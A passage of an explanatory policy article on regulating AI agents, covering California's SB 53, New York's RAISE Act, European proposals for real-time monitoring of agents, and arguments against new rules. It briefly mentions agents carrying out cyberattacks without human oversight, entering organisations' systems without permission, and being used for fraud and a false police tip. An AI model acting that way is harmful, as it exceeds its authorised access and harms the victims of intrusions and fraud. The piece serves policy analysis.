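California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. None of the misuse cases in Anthropic's reports clearly meets this definition, partly because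 people chose the targets. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have met it either.

The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident. Neither state law stops an individual from using an agent for fraud, which ordinary criminal law still covers.

### Europe's gaps

Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that Europe's problem goes beyond a missing rule. Existing cybersecurity frameworks assume human attackers, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed step by step, but agents can work continuously and attempt many steps repeatedly. The two researchers want the EU to monitor agents' activity in real time, invest in AI for defence and depend less on advanced American models.

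The evidence for the last recommendation is strong. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, European defenders lost access to both, and no European law on developers or deployers could have restored that access. The claim that agents increasingly behave as attackers in their own right is less well supported, and finding the person behind an agent is still useful. Real-time monitoring could help counter fast attacks, but it raises the same privacy concerns as monitoring by developers.

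### The case against new rules

Fraud and unauthorised access are already crimes, and opponents of new rules can point out that criminals who ignore those laws will also ignore agent ID rules. The burden of compliance then falls on honest users and small developers. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court warned that the order Amazon wanted "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of computer-crime law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

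Rules can also become outdated quickly. The US agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the ten practices, which is a reason to prefer guidance the agencies can revise.

These arguments are stronger against licences and broad bans than against duties to keep records and report incidents. Criminal law usually applies after the harm, and only if investigators can find and prosecute the culprit. Logs and timely warnings help investigators do this, and they also help victims of accidents, where there may be no culprit. A narrow law could require a developer to notify any organisation whose systems its agent had entered without permission. A company could still take weeks to discover an intrusion, as Anthropic did, but it would then have to tell the victim.
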